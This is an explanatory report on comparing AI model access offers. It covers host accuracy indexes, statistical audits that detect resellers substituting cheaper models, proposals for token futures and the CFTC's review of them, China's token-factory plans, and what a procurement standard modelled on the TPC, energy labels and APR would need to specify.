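Artificial Analysis has compared hosts of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b since August 2025. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes one test in which Artificial Analysis ran a mathematics exam 32 times on each host. Durner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that Amazon's service scored 6.3 points below the leading host on a separate science test, and that accuracy later improved. The improvement would fit a bug better than a deliberate attempt to save money.

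In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) turned such comparisons into an Endpoint Accuracy Index. It runs the official weights on its own machines, following the developer's recommendations, and uses the result as the reference. Each host answers 500 tool-calling questions three times, 250 science questions ten times and 25 questions about long documents ten times. The index is the average of the three scores, each divided by its reference score, so 100% means the host matches the reference.

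The causes of low scores differed by model:

- **GLM-5.2:** Some hosts limited the length of answers so tightly that the model could not finish reasoning. The strictest scored half the reference or less on the science questions.
- **gpt-oss-120b:** Some hosts scored 22% on tool calls, compared with 37% for the reference. Some also produced far less reasoning at the same effort level.
- **DeepSeek V4 Pro:** Most hosts matched the reference within the margin of error.

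The average can hide a serious fault. A host that scores 22% instead of 37% on tool calls but agrees perfectly on the other two tests would still average 86%. A buyer who needs an agent to use tools should look at the separate scores.

Low-scoring hosts generally generated fewer tokens, and the lowest-scoring ones generated about half as many as the reference. They can therefore look cheap per task but cost more per successful task once the buyer includes the cost of checking.

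Some intermediaries now select hosts by quality. OpenRouter's "exacto" option uses only hosts that do well on tool calls, according to the blogger smitchaudhary.

### Testing which model answered

A benchmark may not reveal a substitute model that happens to be good at the questions. Statistical tests look instead for differences in how a host's answers are worded. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the host, and measure how similar they are. In this small invented example, each source answers one question twice:

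| Source | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy | the limit is twice | the limit is double |
| Host | a cap applies here | a cap is twice |

The trusted copy's answers have the same word in three positions, and the host's answers in two. If we compare each trusted answer with each host answer, the average is 0.75 positions. The test combines these averages:

gap = matches within the trusted copy + matches within the host − 2 × matches between them

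Here the gap is 3 + 2 − 1.5 = 3.5. To check whether chance could produce a gap this large, the tester can mix all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the gap, repeating this many times. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the gaps between random groups, the host's behaviour probably differs from the trusted copy's.

With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected changes such as rounding and hidden watermarks 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 hosted copies of four Llama models from nine companies, and 11 failed. Some differed from Meta's weights as much as a different model would. The test cannot identify the cause of a difference, and different wording does not always mean lower accuracy.

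The results also support the hosts' case for lower precision. Together.ai, which had disclosed that it used quantization, passed every test. One of the three researchers co-founded Together.ai, but the paper says the company did not see the work before publication.

### Evidence of substitution in 2026

Recent audits have found stronger signs of substitution among resellers of closed models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developers do not. They used a program that sends prompts designed to tell models apart and finds the known model with the most similar answers. For 11 of 24 offers from three resellers, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two offers of GPT-5, for example, most resembled the small Chinese model GLM-4-9B.

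In controlled trials, the program wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest offers would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance does not explain the 11 it flagged. A match still does not prove which model was running.

Passing the identity test did not guarantee normal quality either. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on medical exam questions through Google but about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though the program identified the model from all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

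*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* reports a similar spread among ten gateways. Its classifier identified 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5. For the gateways, the share ranged from 13% to 97%. The researchers also told GPT-4o about a preference, changed it later and asked about it near the end of a 25-turn conversation. OpenAI's service recalled the facts in all five runs. One gateway recalled them in only one or two, perhaps because it had truncated the conversation or used another model.

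A reseller could also mix models, by answering only a tenth of requests with a cheaper one. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this. The auditor runs the advertised model and calculates how surprising each answer is:

z = (surprise of the answer − surprise expected from the model) ÷ expected spread

Honest hosts use different settings, which tend to shift all the answers together. The auditor therefore adjusts the assumed temperature until the z values average about zero, then counts the answers with z above 3. Answers from another model are more likely to remain outliers. A host fails the audit if it has more outliers than honest settings would produce.

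The test raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 offers that the researchers considered honest. When a tenth of answers came from another model, it detected the mixture at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials. When the answers were long, it detected one older version of the same model 69% of the time if an outside provider served it, but almost never if it came from the developer's own platform. The test treats some rounding as legitimate, so a pass does not mean that the host uses full precision.

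Customers of closed models cannot run the advertised model themselves to check what a reseller is serving. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead repeatedly ask both the reseller and the developer's service to make simple choices, such as picking a number, and compare the answers. This works because models differ in the choices they make most often. With 50 answers to each of five questions, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time for the four models in their cost analysis, when a substitute model answered every request.

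The same answers can show how often a service uses its declared fallback. If the main model picks seven 60% of the time, the fallback 20% and the reseller's service 50%, the fallback is answering about a quarter of the requests (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%). This works only if the choice of model does not depend on the request. For example, a service that switches models when the main model refuses will probably not switch for a harmless question about numbers.

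Changed settings can cause false alarms in these tests too. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit flagged a different model 78% of the time, a small change of temperature only 8% of the time, and a change in effort level 61% of the time. Customers who get less reasoning than they ordered have reason to complain, but they haven't been served the wrong model.

### Speed, waiting time and failures

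Two hosts that return identical answers can still differ greatly in speed. Testers usually measure the wait before the first token and the tokens per second after that. For models that reason before answering, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* comparison measures the wait until the first token of the answer. It averages results from single requests and long agent sessions.

Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists speeds of 1,652 tokens per second for Cerebras, the fastest host, and 473 for the fifth fastest. At high effort, an average Intelligence Index task took 0.9 minutes on Cerebras and 4.9 minutes on Crusoe, the fifth fastest of 15 hosts, according to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. CoreWeave was the cheapest, at 7 cents per task, but was not among the five fastest.

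Some sellers charge extra for speed. Kimi K3.1 Pro and its High Speed version both score 46 on the Intelligence Index, but the faster one costs $4.42 per task instead of $3.68.

To measure availability, Artificial Analysis records the share of requests that fail because of errors, timeouts or usage limits. Small failure rates add up for agents, which make many requests. If each request has an independent 1% chance of failing, an agent that makes 100 requests has a 37% chance of avoiding any failure (0.99¹⁰⁰). Retrying usually helps but takes time. The gateway researchers allowed up to 15 retries and counted them in the waiting time, so some slow answers in their results may have failed at first. They also measured from a single location, so customers elsewhere could see different delays.

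### What a customer can check

Testing a host from outside is cheap:

| Test | What the customer needs | Requests to the host | Charges per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted copy | 200–250 | Under $1 |
| Mei and colleagues | The weights and a graphics processor | 200 | Under $0.16 |
| Miao and colleagues | Answers from the developer's service | 250 | $0.003–$0.048 |

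Miao and colleagues' method also needs 5,000 reference answers, which cost between $0.06 and $0.96 and can be reused. A dishonest host could defeat any of these tests by recognizing the questions and sending them to the right model, though this is harder when the questions look like ordinary work.

For Offer C, the firm could buy reference answers from DeepSeek and compare them with the host's. It would learn more by sending the same 200 contracts to both, because a missed clause matters more to it than a difference in wording. Offers A and B come directly from their developers, so the firm has no independent reference for them. It can save today's answers and repeat the test later. That could reveal an unannounced update, but not whether the model was originally the advertised one.

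Proving that a particular answer came from a particular model requires the host's help. A host could share the seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, so that an auditor with the weights could repeat the calculation. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts this approach with tests that only compare typical behaviour. Cryptographic proofs would be stronger, but Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million parameters. The models in the three offers are far larger.

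## Treating tokens as a tradable commodity

If every seller's tokens were interchangeable, buyers could shop for them the way millers shop for wheat. Wheat is a commodity because it is fungible, meaning a buyer will accept any unit in place of another of the same kind. Buyers and sellers also agree on grades of quality, and anyone can look up the market price.

In 2026, researchers, exchanges and governments proposed turning AI computing into a commodity. Many of the proposals involve futures, which are contracts that fix a price now for a later date. A company that expects to buy tokens in June might buy June futures at $2 per million. If the market price in June is $3, the futures pay the company $1 per million, which offsets its higher bill. If the price is $1, the company loses $1 per million on the futures but saves the same amount on the tokens. Nobody has to deliver tokens under such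 a contract, but both sides must trust the market price used to settle it.

An exchange could base a contract on any of these products:

| Product | Who can supply it | What determines the grade | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of a given chip | Any company that rents out the chip | The type of chip, its location and the rental terms | Rental rates, many of them private |
| A million tokens from a named model | The developer and its resellers, or any host if the model is open-weight | The model's version and settings | Mostly list prices |
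| A million tokens of a stated quality | Any provider whose model passes agreed tests | The tests and pass marks | An index covering many models |

The developer of a closed model sets and publishes the price of its tokens, so traders in Claude Sonnet 5.5 futures would be betting on what Anthropic decides to charge next. Hosts of open-weight models compete on price, but their answers aren't all equally good. A general market in tokens would therefore need an agreed standard of quality. The most detailed proposal is an attempt to define one.

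### The argument that tokens already qualify

Xing (2026) argues in *AI Token Futures Market* that tokens already have the basic attributes of a commodity: they are fungible, they have a standard measure, and companies trade them on a large scale.

Xing argues that tokens of equivalent capability from different providers are "functionally interchangeable" because customers care about the quality and speed of an answer, not which chip produced it. The tokens need not be identical, since crude oil also varies by origin and oil futures still work.

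Xing is right about the chips, but assumes "equivalent capability", which is hard to establish because two models with similar overall scores can differ a great deal on one buyer's task. Xing also reports that prices for tokens of equivalent capability can differ more than tenfold, because of brands, service quality and the effort of finding a better offer. If buyers found the tokens interchangeable, few would knowingly pay ten times as much for them.

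The case for using tokens as a standard measure is that the whole industry quotes prices per million tokens, much as electricity companies charge per kilowatt-hour. Xing acknowledges that tokenizers differ but considers the consensus broad enough for a standard. Unlike a kilowatt-hour, however, a token varies in size between suppliers.

The claim about scale has the best support. Xing puts worldwide sales of model access at more than $10 billion in 2024, growing by over 100% a year. But this total covers very different models, and a large market does not make a product a commodity, as the far larger market for cars shows.

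Futures also need prices that move in both directions, and Xing concedes that tokens only partly meet this condition. The price of output from a GPT-4-level model fell from about $60 per million tokens in early 2023 to less than $1.50 in early 2025, and buyers have little reason to insure against a price that keeps falling. A new data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build, so Xing expects prices to become volatile once demand from robots, vehicles and other applications exceeds supply. The paper therefore recommends launching token futures in 2027 or 2028.

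### The Standard Inference Token

Xing's proposed unit is the Standard Inference Token, which is a token produced by a model that reaches three pass marks:

- 86% on MMLU, the general knowledge exam
- 67% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems
- 92% on GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems

The marks reflect the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in January 2024. Xing compares them to the limits on density and sulfur content that define a grade of crude oil.

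One futures contract, or lot, covers a million standard tokens. At $2 per million, the starting price in Xing's simulation, a lot is worth $2, which is tiny for a futures contract. Xing would require professional market makers to hold at least $50 million in capital and to quote prices for at least 50 lots, or $100 worth of tokens at that price.

The firm with 10,000 contracts to summarize expects to use 136 million tokens, so it might buy 136 lots. These would cover $272 of tokens, but its bill under Offer A is $2,088. To protect the whole bill, the firm would have to buy more lots and hope that OpenAI's price and the futures price moved together.

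The futures settle in cash against an index of providers' prices:

index = Σ weight × adjusted price

adjusted price = provider's price × (reference capability ÷ capability of the provider's model)

Each provider's weight in the index depends on its sales volume and is capped at 30%, so the index needs at least four providers. Prices are adjusted by model score, which is meant to make stronger and weaker models comparable. If the reference model scores 40, a model that scores 60 and costs $3 per million tokens has an adjusted price of $2.

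As with points per dollar, the result depends on where the score's zero is set. Subtracting 20 points from both models' scores lowers the adjusted price to $1.50, which would change the payout to holders of the futures even though nothing in the market had changed. Xing does not specify which capability score to use.

The definition also does not distinguish between kinds of tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices range from $0.40 per million tokens for cached input to $40 for output, so the result would depend heavily on which price the index used.

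To estimate the benefit to buyers, Xing simulated 10,000 possible price paths over three years. In the main scenario, futures reduced the typical variation in a company's yearly token costs by 64%, from $1.80 to $0.65 per million tokens. Xing reports an overall range of 62% to 78%, but the figures for the three scenarios imply reductions of 53% to 70%.

These results rest on assumptions about how token prices will behave, not on records of a token market. The most important assumption is how closely a buyer's own price follows the futures price. If ρ is the correlation between changes in the two prices, the best possible hedge removes this share of the variance in the buyer's costs:

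share removed = ρ²

Hedging with futures removes 72% of the variance at a correlation of 0.85, but only 9% at 0.3. A customer whose provider keeps its list price fixed has no variation to remove, so futures would only add risk.

### Where the standard token breaks down

All three tests are public, so a developer can train a model on the questions. A model's tokens would still count as standard if it scored 93% on GSM8K but only 85% on equally hard new problems, a gap as large as the biggest found with GSM1k. New questions would help, but the grade would change if they were slightly easier or harder than the old ones.

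A seller who had to deliver standard tokens would choose the cheapest model that passed the three tests. Those tests do not cover long documents, tool use or how often the model guesses, so the seller could save money on all of these. The seller could also pick a model that writes long answers or has a tokenizer that cuts text into many pieces, because the contract measures delivery in tokens rather than finished work.

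With cash settlement, nobody has to accept tokens from the cheapest models, but those models can still dominate the index. Suppose three providers of cheap models each have a weight of 30% and an adjusted price of $0.50, and a flagship model has a weight of 10% and an adjusted price of $8. The index is $1.25. If the cheap models' prices then halve and the flagship's price rises by 10%, the index falls by 12% to about $1.11. A company that uses the flagship and bought futures as a hedge now pays more for its tokens and also loses money on the futures.

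The reference model also becomes obsolete. GPT-4 Turbo was among the strongest models in January 2024, but by late 2026 a grade based on it excluded few of the models that buyers were considering. If the exchange keeps the old grade, the futures will track the price of tokens that fewer companies want. If it raises the grade, the index could jump from $0.50 to $5 in a day without any provider changing its prices, and anyone holding futures that expire months later would own a claim on a different product from the one they bought.

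A fixed grade can still be useful for studying price trends, which is how Epoch AI used GPT-4's benchmark scores. Xing's paper advises against futures on chips themselves, partly because of obsolescence. Nvidia brings out a new generation every 18 to 24 months, and a chip could be outdated by the time a 12-month contract expires. Models change even faster. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable went from version 5 to version 5.2 between June and November 2026.

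### The US regulator's doubts

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures exchanges, is more cautious than Xing. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (August 2026) concerns contracts whose value depends on the price of computing power. The agency expects most of them to track chip rental but also mentions "access to a stated volume of LLM inference tokens" as a possible basis.

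The CFTC's preliminary view is that computing power may not yet be fungible, standardized or widely traded enough for a futures market. Prices vary by provider, region and contract type, and companies negotiate many of the largest deals in private. The agency also notes that market participants do not yet agree on which "compute" commodity a contract should cover. It asks whether units from different producers are fungible without adjustment and, if not, "what quality or grade adjustments are necessary".

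An adjustment for chips might account for location or the length of the rental, while one for tokens would also have to account for the quality of the answers. Xing's formula is one attempt at this, and its results depend heavily on the choice of score.

US exchanges may list only futures that are not easy to manipulate. The CFTC asks how an exchange could stop a provider from moving an index by changing its own posted price. This is a particular concern for tokens because providers set their own list prices. In Xing's index, a provider with the maximum weight of 30% and an average adjusted price could raise the index 3% by raising its price 10%, and could profit from the change if it also held futures. Xing proposes limits on how many futures such providers may hold.

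The CFTC received more than 100 responses, according to Srinivasan (2026) in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*. The Hyperliquid Policy Center argued for token-price contracts alongside chip-rental ones, saying that the two cover opposite risks (EconoTimes, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*, 2026). Data centre operators and their lenders lose money when rents fall, while companies that build products on AI models lose money when token prices rise.

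The Policy Center also wants the CFTC to permit several settlement indexes, if each is reliable. Exchanges could then offer separate contracts for cheap and flagship models, which would track a buyer's costs better than a single contract based on a universal token. But each contract would have fewer traders, and a price based on few trades is easier to manipulate.

Kalshi, which runs a market for bets on future events and already offers trading in chip rental prices, prefers contracts for specific chips to a universal unit. According to *Kalshi backs tailored compute derivatives over universal units* (Bulusu, 2026), the company told the CFTC that the market could use separate contracts for the H100, H200 and B200, three Nvidia chips that suit different kinds of work. Xing instead proposes a standard unit equal to one hour on an H100, with other chips converted at a fixed rate. Kalshi has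 a business interest in its position, but the case for separate contracts is even stronger for tokens, because models that pass the same test may have little else in common, while chips of one type share a design and published specifications.

Lai (2026) reports in *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives* that Ornn AI, a compute infrastructure company, asked the CFTC to apply existing law flexibly so that well-designed contracts could develop.

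### Why exchanges began with chip rental

The exchange operator CME Group (2026) announced two futures contracts in August, one for renting Nvidia's H100 chip and one for the newer B200. Each covers 730 hours on one chip, an average month of continuous use. If the rent were $3 an hour, a contract would be worth $2,190. The contracts settle in cash against indexes of hourly rents from the data company Silicon Data. According to CME Group's *Compute Futures*, the indexes cover "neoclouds", or specialized chip-rental companies, and leave out the largest cloud providers.

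CME planned to start trading its compute futures on 5 October, but Campbell, in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, reported that it would not have approval by then. The CFTC extended its review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues". CME's undated product page lists the contracts as "pending regulatory review". *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive has questioned the long review when Kalshi already offers a similar product. Both Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which is CME's main American rival, and the prediction market Polymarket are also working on ways to trade or price computing power, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket US Files AI Compute Contracts as CFTC Seeks Standards*.

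Chip rental is easier to standardize than tokens because an hour has a fixed length and chips of one type have the same design. An exchange can write a contract for chip hours without deciding how good an AI model is. A lot of money is also at stake. The CFTC cites an estimate that the AI computing equipment installed by the end of 2025 provides services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year.

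Even chip-hours are not perfectly fungible. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* notes that capacity varies by location and contract terms, so the index may not follow the rent that a particular customer pays. For someone who buys answers from a model, the chip rent is only one part of the cost:

chip cost per correct answer = (rent per hour ÷ tokens per hour) × tokens per answer ÷ success rate

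Suppose that two invented models run on the same chip at $3 an hour:

| | Tokens per hour | Tokens per answer | Success rate | Chip cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 3 million | 1,000 | 90% | 0.11 cents |
| Model H | 1 million | 6,000 | 60% | 3 cents |

A correct answer from H costs 27 times as much as one from G, although the chip rent is the same for both. If the rent fell by a third, both costs would also fall by a third, and the ratio between them would not change.

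The buyer might not even get that saving. Providers decide how much of a lower rent to pass on, and they must also cover other costs and make a profit. With Offer C, the firm could in principle rent chips and run the open-weight model itself, so the rental price would help it judge whether the host's price was fair. It has no such option with the closed models in Offers A and B. Chip futures are therefore mainly useful to companies that rent out chips, finance them or run models on them.

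### China's plans for the token economy

China's government has promoted the token as a unit of trade. *智能时代的词元经济范式* (李 and 吴, 2026) cites a notice of 25 March 2026 in which the national committee for scientific terms released "ciyuan" for trial use as the Chinese word for token. According to Xinhua's *China rolls out "token factories" to drive AI economy* (2026), the official term gives AI services a standard unit for measuring and settling usage, like the kilowatt-hour for electricity.

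Although the term is standard, the amount of text in a token varies. The *People's Daily*, 人民日报 (2026), explains that one Chinese character usually corresponds to one or two tokens. At that rate, a million tokens might hold between 500,000 and a million characters.

Phone companies already sell tokens by quantity. The same newspaper lists China Telecom's monthly packages of 10, 40 and 80 million tokens for 9.9, 29.9 and 49.9 yuan. The price per million tokens falls from 0.99 yuan in the smallest package to 0.62 yuan in the largest. China Mobile's branch in Hubei province instead sells 18,000 "calls" at an introductory price of 7.9 yuan. Customers therefore cannot directly compare the two companies' prices, let alone the quality of the answers.

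In September, Beijing's city government published an action plan for 2026 to 2028 that promotes "token factories", which are data centres that run models and sell the tokens. These will be graded by common criteria. The Xinhua report *北京发布“词元经济十条” 高标准建设词元工厂* (阳, 2026) lists the criteria: the number of models supported, the speed of token production, the wait for the first token, the share of input read from the cache, and energy efficiency.

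These criteria measure how well a factory runs, but not whether its models' answers are right. A factory could improve its speed by running smaller, weaker models. But the plan's ten measures include evaluating the quality of tokens, so Beijing may add criteria for the answers later.

Other regions are building places to trade tokens. Inner Mongolia opened a platform in May that matches buyers with sellers and settles their payments. 邢 (2026) reports in *China City News* that Guangdong followed in July with a trading centre that is supposed to unify standards and provide outside audits. Chongqing's November plan, described in 钛媒体's *重庆：探索制定词元交易标准和词元结算规则*, divides tokens into general products, products for particular industries and products for limited uses. It also proposes to explore trading standards and settlement rules.

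Chongqing's categories reflect large differences in what buyers will pay. The head of a national data research institute told 邢 that a million tokens might be worth only a few yuan in ordinary conversation, but ten or even hundreds of times as much in medicine or finance. A commodity price can reflect such differences only if the market first separates the products. The categories are not grades of quality, however, because an industry-specific model may be better or worse than a general one.

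Liu Liehong, who heads China's National Data Administration, said on 20 November that the agency would improve standards for metering tokens, billing for them and evaluating their quality, according to 第一财经's business news report *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景 健全词元计量计费、质量测评等标准规范* (2026). He did not say how it would measure quality.

24/7 Wall St.'s *China moves to standardize AI token pricing with "token factories" plan* (2026) predicted a "state-defined token price", probably referring to the same speech. The article relies on a social media post, and Liu's reported remarks do not mention an official price. Standard billing rules could make bills easier to compare while still letting sellers set their own prices.

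China's trade promotion council reports in *China launches new data pilots, tests token subscriptions* (CCPIT, 2026) that Liu's agency is also studying payment based on results. The firm with the contracts could then pay for each correct summary, and the seller would bear the cost of long reasoning and failed attempts. The two sides would still have to agree on what counts as a correct summary and who checks it.

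## What a standard for comparable offerings would have to specify

Buyers of databases, household appliances and loans once could not compare sellers' claims. Each market ended up with common rules, but each set had weaknesses that sellers could exploit.

### Databases: price divided by performance

In the early 1980s, companies began recording everyday transactions such as cash withdrawals directly in online databases, and the makers of these systems competed over speed. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) reports that many of them quoted results from TP1, a test that imitated cash machines but left out the network and the customers, which inflated the scores. In 1985 Jim Gray and 24 others published a stricter test, but nobody enforced it, and makers often dropped key requirements to get better results.

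In August 1988 eight companies founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which turned Gray's ideas into rules. Under its first test, TPC-A, every seller ran the same simple banking workload, and its system had to complete 90% of transactions in under two seconds. Each seller published the number of transactions per second, the price of the whole system divided by that number, and a report disclosing all the test data.

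A later test, TPC-C, counted transactions per minute and five years of costs. A disclosure report from TPC (1998) gives these figures for one system:

$2,224,842.20 ÷ 20,170.63 transactions per minute = $110.30

The report also names the auditor and the date on which customers could get the system.

The price had to cover the whole system because sellers had often quoted only part of it. The TPC weakened this rule in 1990 with a second test, TPC-B, which left out the terminals and the network. Opponents objected that this raised the measured speed and lowered the price. Both tests used the name "tps" (transactions per second) for their unit, but the first TPC-A result was $25,500 per tps and the first TPC-B result, about a year later, was $4,167.

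In 1993 a consulting firm accused Oracle of adding an option to its database solely to raise its TPC-A score. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules, which did not mention such features. The TPC then banned "benchmark specials", meaning anything that serves mainly to raise a score and has no use in real work. Oracle withdrew its results without testing the option against the new rule, and the TPC never decided the case.

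According to the TPC's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, every result since January 1994 has also needed an auditor's approval before publication, and sellers must withdraw results from improper tests. The TPC has fined companies for serious violations.

These rules would work less well for language models. The TPC can make its workload public because a database cannot pass the tests by remembering answers. The TPC also does not have to judge how good a transaction is. Customers also run the database systems they buy, whereas a model's host can replace the model overnight.

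### Appliances: grades that fill up

The EU energy label grades appliances by how much energy they use in a prescribed test. A fridge's grade depends on how its electricity use compares with that of a standard fridge of similar size. The label works because the law makes it compulsory, the unit of energy is the same for every brand, and shoppers understand a letter at a glance.

The EU energy label originally graded products from A to G. As products improved, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ at the top, and by 2012 the worst new fridges that manufacturers could legally sell were rated A+. In 2021 the EU returned to a scale from A to G for fridges and several other products, and a fridge that had been A+++ could become a C. The new rules aim to leave the top grade empty at first. The European Commission must consider another rescaling when 30% of the units sold reach A, or 50% reach A or B.

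Manufacturers can design products to do well in energy-label tests rather than in the home, so EU law bans products that detect a test and change their behaviour to get a better grade. The tests can also be unrealistic. In 2018 an EU court struck down the energy label for vacuum cleaners because the test used an empty dust container. Fridge grades adjust for size, so a large fridge can have a better grade than a small one that uses less electricity.

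Language models crowd the top scores on a benchmark within months, whereas fridges take decades to crowd the top energy grades. A fridge is also easier to grade because it does one job and its performance changes little after it is sold.

### Loans: one formula for fees and interest

A lender can advertise a low interest rate and make up the difference with fees. The annual percentage rate (APR), which US lenders have had to disclose since 1969, combines the two. In its basic form, it is the rate that solves this equation:

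money received = Σ payment ÷ (1 + APR)^(years until the payment)

Suppose one lender offers $1,000 at 5% interest but keeps $50 as a fee, and another offers $1,000 at 9% with no fee. Over one year, the first borrower receives $950 and repays $1,050, so the APR is 10.5% (1,050 ÷ 950 = 1.105). The second loan is cheaper, at 9%. If both loans last two years, with interest due each year, the first loan's APR falls to 7.8%, making it the cheaper one.

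The APR works because the law prescribes the formula and the charges that go into it. Lenders respond by moving charges outside the definition. For example, the advertised APR of a US credit card leaves out the annual fee. In Britain, a lender can advertise a "representative" APR that only 51% of its borrowers get.

A similar formula for model access would need an assumed job, just as the APR needs an assumed length of loan. It would also have to measure quality. The APR only has to measure what the customer pays, because a borrowed dollar is worth the same from any lender.

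### What the rules would have to cover

A standard would have to specify a common unit, and tokens are not one because different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Sellers could still bill by the token if they published how many tokens their tokenizers produce from a fixed set of texts in several languages and kinds of code. For output, the unit would have to be a finished piece of work, such as one reviewed contract, because customers cannot count the characters in hidden reasoning.

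A standard would need a separate basket of tasks for each common kind of work and should not average the results into one score. One model can be cheaper than another for engineering work but more expensive for professional tasks, so a combined score would mislead both kinds of buyer. The TPC has one test for everyday transactions and another for complex business queries. Narrower baskets match a buyer's work better, but each one costs money to write and maintain.

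**Sealed questions with regular replacements.** To limit contamination, a tester with 400 sealed questions could retire and publish 100 every quarter and write 100 replacements, so that no question stays in use for more than a year. To check whether the new questions are harder, the tester could run the same several open-weight models on its own machines each quarter. Those models do not change, so any clear drop in their scores must come from the questions.

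The standard should require sellers to state whether a score comes from a common harness or their own, because scores depend on the harness. A company that will put a model into its own software needs a result from the common harness, while one buying a finished agent needs a result from the seller's. Each effort level would count as a separate offer with its own score and cost. Adopting the TPC's ban on benchmark specials, which are systems built mainly to score well on a benchmark, would also help against entries like Meta's customized Llama 4.

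**A fixed version and notice of changes.** A product name such as "DeepSeek V4 Flash" can refer to more than one model. A version number would have to identify everything that can change the model's answers, including the rounding of the weights, the chat template, the default settings and any fallback model. Sellers would promise either to keep that version until a stated date or to give notice of a change and submit the new version for testing.

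A price list does not show what a task will cost, so the tester would run the basket of tasks and publish the average charge per task, including charges for reasoning, storage, tools and failed attempts. The seller should also state the range within which most charges fall, because an average does not show how expensive some tasks can be.

**Error margins.** To show which leads could be due to chance, the tester would have to publish the number of questions, the interval around each score and a question-by-question comparison of the models. AI 800-3, a report on statistics that NIST published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from expected accuracy on similar questions. A buyer needs the second figure because its own documents are not in the benchmark, but that figure is less certain. The report demonstrates a statistical method for estimating both figures,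 using 22 leading models and three benchmarks.

**Speed and availability.** The TPC-A database benchmark included a time limit, so a system could not raise its throughput by keeping customers waiting. A standard for model access could set a similar limit for baskets of tasks where somebody is waiting for the answer. For other baskets, it could report the waiting time and the share of failed requests. Tests would have to run at different hours and from several places.

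The standard should require an auditor to check for substituted models through ordinary customer accounts, because a host that recognised the auditor could send its requests to a better model than customers get. The auditor would also need to inspect the host's systems, since outside checks of hidden reasoning are easy to fool. As at the TPC, results should be approved before publication, and false results should lead to withdrawal and fines.

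### An offer sheet for the contract job

Suppose that such a standard existed and included a basket called "contract review, English". It contains 400 sealed supply contracts, averaging 36,000 characters, and a set of company rules to check them against. The auditor has run the firm's three offers once each in the common harness. All the figures are invented:

| | Offer A | Offer B | Offer C |
|---|---|---|---|
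| Effort level | High | Medium | Max |
| Version fixed until | 30 June 2027 | 31 March 2027 | 31 January 2027 |
| Average charge per contract | $0.24 | $0.11 | $0.04 |
| Range of 90% of charges | $0.15–$0.52 | $0.07–$0.21 | $0.02–$0.11 |
| Summary and checks correct | 95% ± 2 | 92% ± 3 | 80% ± 4 |
| Missed a liability or renewal clause | 2% ± 1 | 5% ± 2 | 9% ± 3 |
| 95% of answers arrive within | 70 seconds | 40 seconds | 150 seconds |
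| Failed requests | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The firm can now estimate its bill for 10,000 contracts at $2,400 with A, $1,100 with B and $400 with C. Its earlier estimates, which assumed the same token counts for all three models, were $2,088, $524 and $249, so the estimate for B has roughly doubled.

The firm can also use the sheet to compare cost per success. If it costs $5 to have a reviewer check each result, a correct result costs $5.52 with A, $5.55 with B and $6.30 with C. The 15-point gap in success rates between A and C is far too large to be due to chance, so the firm can drop C if it plans to check every result.

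Only A was right on 26 of the 400 contracts, and only B was right on 14. A's lead is therefore 3.0 points, but the margin of error is 3.1 points, so the sheet doesn't show which is right more often. A has a clear lead on the errors that matter most, since it missed an important clause in 8 contracts and B did in 20. If the firm used the results unchecked and worried only about those errors, A's extra 13 cents per contract would pay off once a missed clause cost more than $4.33 on average.

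Some comparisons remain impossible. The firm's contracts may be longer or more poorly scanned than those in the basket, and its rules may be more unusual. The results apply to the common harness, which may suit one model better than the firm's own software does. The results also don't show how B would perform at high effort, unless B's seller paid for a second test. After January, the host of Offer C may switch to a different version of the model.

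The firm would therefore still want to test the offers on its own contracts, but it could leave out C. Checking the results for 200 contracts would cost $2,000 for two offers, compared with $3,000 for three.

### What existing standards cover

NIST's draft guidance on benchmark testing, published in January 2026, comes closest to describing good testing. It covers choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results, and its intended readers include procurement specialists. According to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the guidance also covers an agent's harness, its token, time and money budgets, and its stopping conditions. This would help with declared harnesses and error margins, but the guidance sets no baskets, prices or pass marks. The international guidance from NAAIMES doesn't cover how to interpret results or the special problems of testing agents.

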